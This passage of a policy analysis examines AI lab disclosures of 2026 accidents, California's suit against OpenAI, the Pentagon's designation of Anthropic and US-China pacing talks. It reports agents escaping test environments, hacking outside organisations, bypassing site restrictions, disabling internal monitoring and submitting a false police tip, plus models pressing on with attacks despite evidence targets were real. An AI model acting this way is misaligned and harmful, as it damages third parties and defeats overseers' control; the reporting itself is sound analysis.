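Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third. This makes its disclosure more voluntary than OpenAI's, since Hugging Face had already caught the intruder and told the public. Anthropic could probably have told its victims privately and avoided publicity, at least for a while. But it also had something to gain. It praised OpenAI for publishing and then listed four ways in which its own accidents were different:

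- Anthropic had found them through its own review, before the victims did.
- Its models had used an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of an isolated environment.
- The cause was closer to an operational failure than to bad behaviour by the models.
- Its most recent model had stopped on realising that the target was real.

On 9 September, six weeks later, Anthropic took back the third point and weakened the fourth. It reported that its models had tended to misread strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. It said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements that they believed they were in a simulation. Its researchers had replayed parts of the test with the malicious software, giving the model clearer signs that the computers were real, and the model usually carried on until the evidence was unmistakable.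 When they replayed the case in which the newest model had stopped, it kept attacking in most of the replays, so its stopping in July may have been luck.

Anthropic's first search had also missed some transcripts, including one from January in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It blamed the errors in its July account partly on wanting to publish quickly. It has since signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but the episode is a good reason to treat a company's first report of an accident as provisional, especially where it compares the company favourably with a competitor.

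On 9 October Anthropic reported further unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. Claude had submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on live websites (Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. The headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, describes this more severely than Anthropic did. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

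In the case that drew the most attention, Anthropic had set its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model submitted a false tip on one of those pages, a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. CBS News (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later. The police said such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026) and called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

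### What Chinese state media made of the accidents

Xinhua reported Anthropic's July disclosure without comment. Its article, *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), names the three models, explains the mistake with Irregular and ends with Anthropic's promise to improve. If anything, the article is more favorable to Anthropic than the company's own post. It reports that Anthropic found no evidence of theft or exposure of sensitive information, while the post describes one model extracting login credentials from one victim and another taking them from a security company. Xinhua's November story about California's lawsuit against OpenAI is just as restrained and includes OpenAI's account of its new safeguards.

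*Global Times*, a newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, used the Hugging Face case to criticise America's closed approach to AI. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse data from the attack, leading American models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the staff turned to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026) quoted a Chinese analyst who said the incident had exposed structural flaws in the American approach.

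Hugging Face confirmed that it had used GLM-5.2, so the basic facts are right, but "rein in" exaggerates what the model did. Hugging Face's own security team and software had detected and stopped the intrusion, and GLM-5.2 helped analyse it. The criticism of American safeguards is also fair. OpenAI effectively accepted it by adding Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller access to its models.

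The conclusion about American and Chinese AI is much weaker. Hugging Face needed a model that it could run itself and that would not refuse, and any capable open-weight model would have given it the same advantage, wherever it was made. The article also leaves out a drawback of GLM-5.2's readiness to help, which is that it refused none of the exploit-writing tasks in CAISI's July tests. Like models that refuse defenders, it cannot easily tell a defender from an attacker, but it errs by helping attackers.

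The accident did not harm China, so *Global Times* could not readily present it as a grievance and instead used it to answer the American case against Chinese models. Its article appeared on 23 July, when Washington was reportedly considering a ban on those models, and quoted American companies that opposed one. The accident was a useful example because a Chinese model had just helped an American company clean up after an American model. The only Chinese official quoted, the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian, was not discussing the accident. He was responding to Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot AI had stolen from Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model, and he objected to turning technology into a political tool. Another expert, Liu Dian of Fudan University, wanted the two countries to work together on monitoring risks and responding to security problems, which is close to the incident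 channel their governments are now planning.

Chinese critics who want to blame American companies alone would have to account for Britain's role. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access in some of its hacking tests to make them more realistic. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet in unintended ways during one of these tests, and the institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)). China's government laboratories would face the same trade-off if they tested models this way, because a realistic test needs some of the access that makes an accident possible.

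### California's lawsuit

The most serious response came from California, where both companies have their headquarters. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its precautions.

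OpenAI's own publications supplied much of the material for California's lawsuit. Its August report described the warnings it had missed in May and July, and Axios summarised the report in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Boone (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also cited OpenAI's October report, which revealed that agents inside the company could disable its monitoring, and its November research on how models become harder to supervise as they improve. OpenAI's own state government imposed the disclosure penalty here in a very direct form.

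But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of keeping information back. He says the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had told the public about only 27 of those cases. He also says it answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts and redacted messages. "Loss of control" could cover anything from an agent opening a forbidden web page to an incident like the Hugging Face one, so the gap of more than fifty cases is hard to interpret without the details, which Bonta says OpenAI is withholding.

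One of the complaint's claims does not match OpenAI's published account. Bonta writes that, according to OpenAI, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI wrote in its August report that its own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July and that the company then contacted Hugging Face. A court can settle which account is right from the messages between the two companies. Either way, Hugging Face had announced the intrusion three days before OpenAI's alarm.

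OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. His claim has support, since METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log such behaviour systematically and independent researchers to investigate the worst cases, or at least review the findings (The Decoder). Pusateri's reply is a weaker answer to the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI had promised about its own tests.

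### Which costs a lab would fear

The companies' largest immediate setbacks came from their own decisions. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks for rewards, on the models it planned to release next. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company reported significant cost and delay. Anthropic also paused some training and moved staff to security work, and those teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person.

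Most of these setbacks come from the accidents rather than from disclosing them, since a company that had kept quiet would still have needed to repair its test environments. Publicity may have made the pauses longer, though neither company has said so. Anthropic's suspension of live internet access in its evaluations also has a drawback for everyone else, because testing a model offline is safer but reveals less about what it would do with a connection.

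The fine is probably the least serious part of the lawsuit for OpenAI. Bonta wants 2,500 dollars for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of the 80 or so incidents as one violation, the total would be about 400,000 dollars, which is trivial for OpenAI. Counting each misled customer as a violation would make the total far larger. Bonta is also asking the court to take any profits from the alleged violations and to order changes in how OpenAI works. If such an order let a judge decide when OpenAI may test its models, the judge would have more power over the company than any foreign ministry has.

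*Global Times* has no comparable power. Anthropic already refuses to sell to Chinese companies, so Beijing has little business to take away from it. Unfavourable coverage could still lead American companies to lose customers elsewhere, particularly buyers choosing between an American service and a free Chinese model, but the loss would be slow and hard to attribute to one accident. A general counsel deciding what to publish would reasonably worry more about California or Australia than about China. Australia is a market, and its government had an actual breach to complain about.

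The dates explain much of the anger.

| Accident | When it happened | Who found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | From 10 July | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI agents at Australia's Medicare statistics site | 18 June | OpenAI | 23 September |
| Three Claude models in hacking tests | From April | Anthropic | 30 July |
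| Early Claude Opus 4.6 in a hacking test | January | Anthropic | 9 September |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip | 18 July | Anthropic | 9 October |

In four of the five cases the company found the accident itself, and most of the people affected did not know about it until the company told them. Albanese and the Philadelphia police both objected to the delay. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of connecting the two events, and Hugging Face thanked it for its cooperation. This is a small sample, and Hugging Face also had a business reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Still, domestic and allied critics objected to delay at least as much as to the accidents themselves, so a company could reduce such criticism by reporting sooner.

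It is hard to control which country the next accident will affect. OpenAI's agents went to the Australian sites because the sites held data that the agents had been told to collect. Agents looking for Chinese health statistics might have treated a ministry's website in Beijing the same way. China would then have had a grievance against an American company, when it already accuses the US government of cyber-attacks. An apology after three months would probably have been received worse in Beijing than in Canberra.

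## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In March 2026 the Pentagon formally named Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to drop two restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic says the label had never before been applied to an American company. The dispute was over limits the company had set to prevent harm, whereas Australia and California had confronted OpenAI over accidents.

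### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down. The military's version of Claude had looser terms than the public one, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The terms still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit and could not see what the military asked the model. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance while these limits were in place, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to 200 million dollars.

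That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would have a veto over the military. He said that if Anthropic did not give way by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would either name it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the two threats implied that Claude was both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

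Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of "putting AMERICAN LIVES at risk". Hegseth wrote that Anthropic wanted to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, an order that government lawyers later conceded had no legal basis. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

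Amodei gave different kinds of reasons for his two limits. He told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough to use lethal force autonomously. Accidents that Anthropic disclosed later in the year support this safety claim, because its models had misjudged whether their targets were real. His objection to surveillance was mostly about law and politics. He thought AI made possible a kind of monitoring that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing statutes, and testing a model cannot settle whether he was right.

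### What the Pentagon feared

Michael set out the official reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. By the summer the government's lawyers had dropped Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

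The narrower fear has some technical basis, and it resembles the House committees' worry about hidden behaviour in Chinese models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic's own researchers trained models to misbehave only on a particular cue and found that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. But the government conceded that Anthropic's models are no riskier in this respect than any other supplier's. The Pentagon also tests each new version and decides when to install it, and it did not explain why its tests would be inadequate.

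Michael therefore had to explain why Anthropic in particular was untrustworthy. He cited the contract dispute, the company's statements to the press and two incidents. In the first, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad, which according to press reports was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei had since told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. In the second, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had proposed at a meeting in December that the military call them in real time to request an exception to a limit.

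The government's best argument is based on the proposed phone call. Anthropic says no private company should have a role in operational decisions, but it would have had one if a commander had to call it during a battle. Elected officials, unlike Amodei, answer to voters and courts for how the military acts. The Pentagon had good reason to want a supplier without such conditions.

Anthropic's best argument is that the Pentagon could have switched to another company's model, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do. The limits were also in a contract that officials had read and worked under for two years, whereas saboteurs usually hide their intentions. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Government agencies continued to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model that spring.

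### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to file two lawsuits, both on 9 March. Within three weeks, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the first designation and the president's order. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges there compared "financial harm to a single private company" with court management of military AI during an active conflict.

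| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 military procurement provision | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose acts count | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 to 1 |
| Why officials acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

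Lin held that the older law concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. She also found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. They had raised no doubts about its trustworthiness until the dispute reached the newspapers, and Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. She thought the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", and the likely audience was other AI companies and contractors. Officials normally seek their audience's approval for a securitizing move, but this one was meant as a warning to its audience.

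Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao in Washington, read the 2018 law much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function to the government. Anthropic decides how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon needs new versions because it cannot rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon therefore depends on a company that shapes the product according to its own views about proper use. The majority accepted that Anthropic's motives might be noble, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

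On this reading, a developer's ordinary influence over its own model is a security risk. Every developer trains its models, and most train them to refuse some requests. The majority could answer that the law requires the secretary to judge the risk serious enough to act on, but he can still choose among developers largely according to whom he trusts. The majority did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or planned to.

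Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" when the court heard the case in May (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). In her dissent she pointed out that the statute lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", which suggests that it involves deceit. She did not think Congress had meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. Her reading fits the law's purpose better than the majority's. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) similarly criticizes the majority for taking key meanings from a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

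On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

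### Whether officials invoked China

Trump's post, Hegseth's post and the passages of Michael's memo that Lin quoted do not mention China. The "hostile party" in the memo is Anthropic. But shortly before the deadline, Michael told CBS News that the military had to be prepared for what China was doing, and so would not promise a company in writing to forgo a means of defence. China was thus part of the argument for "all lawful uses", but the formal case for the designation rested on distrust of an American supplier.

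Anthropic invoked China more readily. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei listed the company's services to national security, including giving up revenue by cutting off Chinese-controlled firms. Its supporters did the same in October, when Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, and other former security officials told the appeals court that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

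Anthropic also benefited from a Chinese company's lawsuit. Nine days before Lin's ruling, the Washington appeals court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and a chance to reply before listing it as a Chinese military company. Lin relied on that decision when she held that Anthropic deserved the same.

### The race as a reason not to regulate

Michael's remark belongs to a wider argument that the United States cannot accept safety limits while it is competing with China. Vice President JD Vance made the case to foreign governments at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, warning that heavy regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI,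 wins." In his January memorandum, Hegseth applied the idea to weapons, arguing that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, in which a model does not always do what people intend.

In the summer of 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that a patchwork of rules would help China, but the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and gave the race with America's adversaries as a reason.

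AI companies helped to spread the argument. In a March 2025 proposal for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also asked for the right to train on copyrighted work, writing that if Chinese developers had that data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Copyright has little to do with safety or defence, so this was a commercial request justified on security grounds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed a licensing agency for powerful models in Senate testimony in 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

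In its submission that month, Anthropic also started from the rivalry with China but made different requests, including tighter chip export controls and government testing of models for national security risks. Testing would bind Anthropic too, which counts in its favour, while export controls mainly burden its Chinese competitors and the companies that sell them chips. Amodei has since repeated the call to keep the American lead. A company that keeps telling officials they are in a race for survival has weak grounds to complain when they conclude that its own limits slow them down, although that does not make the Pentagon's label lawful.

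### Mutually assured deregulation, and the reply

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri criticizes the race argument in his essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by giving up safety rules to win the race, and he says this belief rests on three false promises.

The first is a lasting lead. Abiri notes that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country would be giving up permanent protection for a temporary advantage. Those figures come from ratings by chatbot users, which are a poor guide to dangerous abilities. The lead in CAISI's 2026 tests was seven or eight months, which is larger than one would expect from Abiri's figures but still short compared with how long laws last.

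The second is faster innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and that environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. The car example shows that regulation can help an industry, but it is weak evidence about AI, because car rules created demand for a new product, whereas a rule that delays a model's release may have no other effect.

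The third is national security. Abiri argues that deregulation first gives adversaries tools for information warfare, then makes biological weapons easier to build, and eventually leads to AI systems that nobody can control. His claim that it guarantees this loss of control is too strong, but his argument holds without it, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers Americans wherever its developer is based. Each government removes safeguards because it fears the other will, which leaves both less safe.

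The strongest reply is that all these dangers are real, but falling behind is dangerous too. If the United States slows down alone, the most capable models may come from less careful developers, or from a government that would use them against the United States. A country also needs a lead over its rival to be able to pause when a model starts to look dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in *Situational Awareness*.

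*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a simple model of when the reply works. Teams race to build a powerful AI, and the leader has a head start *d*. Each team picks a level of caution between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI turns out safe if it wins, and each unit of caution reduces its speed by one unit. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind a rival winning safely, to 1, where it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If the teams know one another's strength, the leader ends up with caution of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1. If the leader were more cautious than that, the team behind would gain by cutting its own caution to overtake.

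In the model, with a head start of 0.3 and complete enmity, the AI is safe 30% of the time. Doubling the head start or halving the enmity raises this to 60%. The first result supports Aschenbrenner, and the second supports Abiri's view that the contest itself is the problem. The model assumes a single finish line and a leader who uses its whole advantage for caution. Vance and Trump want the advantage, but they have not said how much of it they would use that way.

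The reply is therefore a good argument against a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one against testing, reporting accidents or securing model parameters, which take little time compared with a lead of several months. China also makes its developers test their models, so American rules of this kind would not burden only American developers.

Anthropic's two limits did not slow the development of Claude, because they governed only what the military did with a finished model. They could still have put the military at a disadvantage in a war against an opponent whose weapons needed no human approval, which is the Pentagon's best version of the race argument. But Hegseth could have met that need by buying another company's model for autonomous weapons. Instead he ordered the military to stop using Claude for any purpose, though he had called its abilities "exquisite".

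## The Amodei essay and the US-China talks of autumn 2026

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a danger to the American armed forces, but Beijing treated the company as speaking for American strategy. Anthropic's statements became part of a negotiation that began in May 2026, when President Trump visited China and agreed with Xi Jinping that their governments should discuss AI. Each side then used safety claims to argue about what the talks should cover and who should make concessions first.

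### Two sets of terms

American and Chinese officials had met once before to discuss the dangers of AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained that China was misusing the technology, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on it, and no second meeting followed. Tarun Chhabra, one of the two officials who led the American team, later joined Anthropic. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor Washington could control in keeping China from catching up.

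Anthropic published its policy paper *2028* (2026) on 14 May, during Trump's visit and while Congress was debating export controls, as The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* (2026) noted. *2028* describes two possible futures. In one, Washington tightens its chip controls and stops distillation, and by 2028 democracies lead by 12 to 24 months. In the other, Washington does neither, and Chinese models stay close to the best American ones or overtake them.

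Anthropic also argued that a close race would harm safety by pushing companies in both countries to release models without proper testing and making governments reluctant to regulate. As evidence that Chinese developers were careless, it cited CAISI's 94% jailbreak figure for DeepSeek and a count showing that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. It supported talks with Chinese experts but thought they would go best while the United States kept "a large capabilities advantage".

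An issue of the ChinAI newsletter, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, disputed seven of the paper's assumptions, beginning with its deadline. In January 2025 Amodei had expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, but the paper made 2028 the decisive year. The change is awkward for Anthropic, which wants Congress to act at once. This objection is weaker than it was in May, however, because the delay was short and AI companies reported much faster progress from that summer. Anthropic also warned that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, yet it wanted to "lock in" a lead, which is hard to do in a contest that never ends.

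Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV that often signals official thinking, set out the Chinese terms on 30 August. According to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the account accused Anthropic of bad behaviour and said the United States must prove that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussions. It also wanted all participants to jointly draw the line "between genuine security threats and mere technological competition".

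This was a bargaining condition, and Washington could not have met it in time for Xi's state visit on 24 September. The Chinese complaint identified a real gap, because no federal law makes American AI companies submit to outside audits. A California law of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to undergo audits, and Trump had ordered his Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Equal disclosure would have been awkward for Beijing too, because Chinese developers give their test results to regulators and publish little about their models' dangerous abilities. If "the same rules" meant publishing as much as OpenAI or Anthropic does, most Chinese labs would have had to change more than the American ones.

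The demand for a jointly drawn line also raises a reasonable question, because Anthropic's ownership rule and Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order on Fable both mixed concerns about misuse with concerns about competition. But if both governments had to approve the line, Beijing would have a say over American export controls, which no administration is likely to accept. The word "substantive" left China a way out, since its officials could attend a meeting and call it preliminary.

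### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. He feared that this recursive self-improvement could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. His other reason was OpenAI's accident at Hugging Face. He wrote that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

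It will be clear by September 2027 whether that forecast came true. It is a judgement about how quickly AI abilities will grow, which the accident can't establish. Amodei has better support for his claim that every leading developer should act as if the accident had happened to it. He mentioned that Anthropic had had similar, less severe accidents.

Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and he compares studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could make good use of extra time. He wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would go on training models but take long enough to make them safe, and outsiders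 would confirm that they had.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would need government help because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. "Global pacing will require cooperation with China," Amodei wrote, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report.

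*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarises four agreements that Amodei thought Washington might seek with Beijing. The last column below lists what inspectors would need to see to verify that each side was complying.

| Agreement | Amodei's view of its chances | What a government would have to show its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Feasible | How its companies' models answer dangerous biology questions |
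| Testing before release, through a global standards body | Hard to give it any force | Unreleased models, or detailed test results |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement, like the SALT arms treaties | Only just possible | How companies use their chips for research |
| Full pause | Unlikely soon | Nearly all large-scale computing |

This would be much harder to verify than the SALT arms control agreements. Satellites could count missile silos, so neither superpower had to let the other inside, but satellites cannot photograph a company using one model to design the next.

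Amodei also wanted to keep the American lead. He agreed with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", and he called for Washington to continue withholding advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Parekh adds that he wanted a crackdown on smuggling, distillation, remote access to chips and theft of model parameters, and that he said this mattered for a period of three to five years. He wanted the lead partly so that democracies could slow down. He argued that they can slow by only as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further.

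In a June essay, Amodei had described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies protected by export controls, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. By September he had added China as a partner but still supported export controls.

### How Beijing and others replied

Within a day, on 13 September, a *Global Times* editorial dismissed the essay as a veiled call to contain China, "packed with containment provisions" and in essence a "Cold War playbook" for AI. A Western technology site had used nearly the same phrase about Amodei's June essay, so the Cold War comparison did not depend on Chinese hostility. The September essay does contain measures against China, but the editorial was wrong to treat them as its whole purpose. The essay is mostly about restraining American companies, and its first step binds only Anthropic.

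The foreign ministry replied on 14 September, ten days before the summit. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together. He did not say whether he was objecting to Amodei's fear of Chinese military domination, which is a political judgement about his own government, or dismissing his fear of agents that escape human control, a concern that would appear in a leading party journal two months later.

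Amodei's account of China has a weakness that Guo could have used. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". But the accident that had persuaded Amodei to write the essay happened at an American company, which Australia and California were about to accuse of carelessness. However, Chinese models do have weaker safeguards in several of CAISI's tests. No Chinese lab has disclosed an accident like the one at Hugging Face, although they publish so little that they might not disclose one.

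Bauschard's own objection is that Amodei never explains what a Chinese lead would consist of. A better model does not by itself produce drones, which also need factories, minerals, energy and trained engineers, and China has plenty of those. Amodei could answer that this makes a Chinese lead in models more dangerous, since China could turn it into weapons faster. Either way, Amodei's argument depends on a lead providing a particular ability, such as carrying out a cyber-attack the other side cannot stop. Bauschard also thinks Amodei wrongly assumes that Chinese AI would obey the state, but the passage he quotes covers the possibility that Beijing loses control.

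Anthropic's market position complicated the proposal at home. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in front has the least to lose if everyone slows down together. The heads of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and SpaceX also responded favourably, so the proposal was not simply a way of protecting Anthropic from them. But Trump played down the calls for government action and said that the United States was leading China.

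### Whether the two aims fit together

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked, if Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" She thinks each government wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it.

Under Amodei's rule, the United States stays ahead as long as American companies slow down by less than the American lead plus however long Chinese companies slow down. CAISI estimated from its 2026 tests that the lead was about seven or eight months, although it may be larger if American companies have better models that they haven't released. Amodei wants American companies to slow down by 12 to 24 months. On CAISI's figures, Chinese companies would have to slow down by more than four or five months for the United States to stay ahead after a 12-month delay,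 and by more than sixteen or seventeen months after a 24-month delay.

Amodei wants both chip controls and an agreement because chip controls increase *L* and an agreement increases *C*, so each can make up for a shortage of the other. The 12 to 24 months of lead that Anthropic had asked for in May would cover the whole slowdown without any help from Beijing. But the sum leaves out the effect of chip controls on *C*, since China may refuse to slow down for a country that is trying to hold it back. By Amodei's own reasoning, chip controls are worth having only if they add more months to *L* than they take away from *C*.

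Anthropic's accusations of copying also complicate its case. The company argued in May that Chinese labs stay close to the frontier partly by distilling American models. If that is right, an American slowdown would leave them less to copy, and they would slow down to some extent without any agreement. How much they would slow depends on how much of their progress comes from copying, and the published evidence is not enough to determine that. A government that believes the strongest version of the accusation should be less worried about pacing than Amodei is.

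The history of arms control gives mixed evidence on whether a lead helps talks. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs and proposed international control of atomic energy, but it wanted to keep its bombs until the inspection system was working. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. In 1963 the United States was far ahead in warheads, but Moscow still signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Moscow could accept the treaty because it could keep building weapons and catch up.

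Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, apply the same reasoning to AI. They think Beijing will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to threaten China with throttling to encourage a deal that binds both countries. Washington could withdraw that threat in return for concessions. Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep export controls in place during the talks, which leaves Beijing with no concession it could make to have them lifted. China's ban on Japanese seafood likewise has no stated condition for ending.

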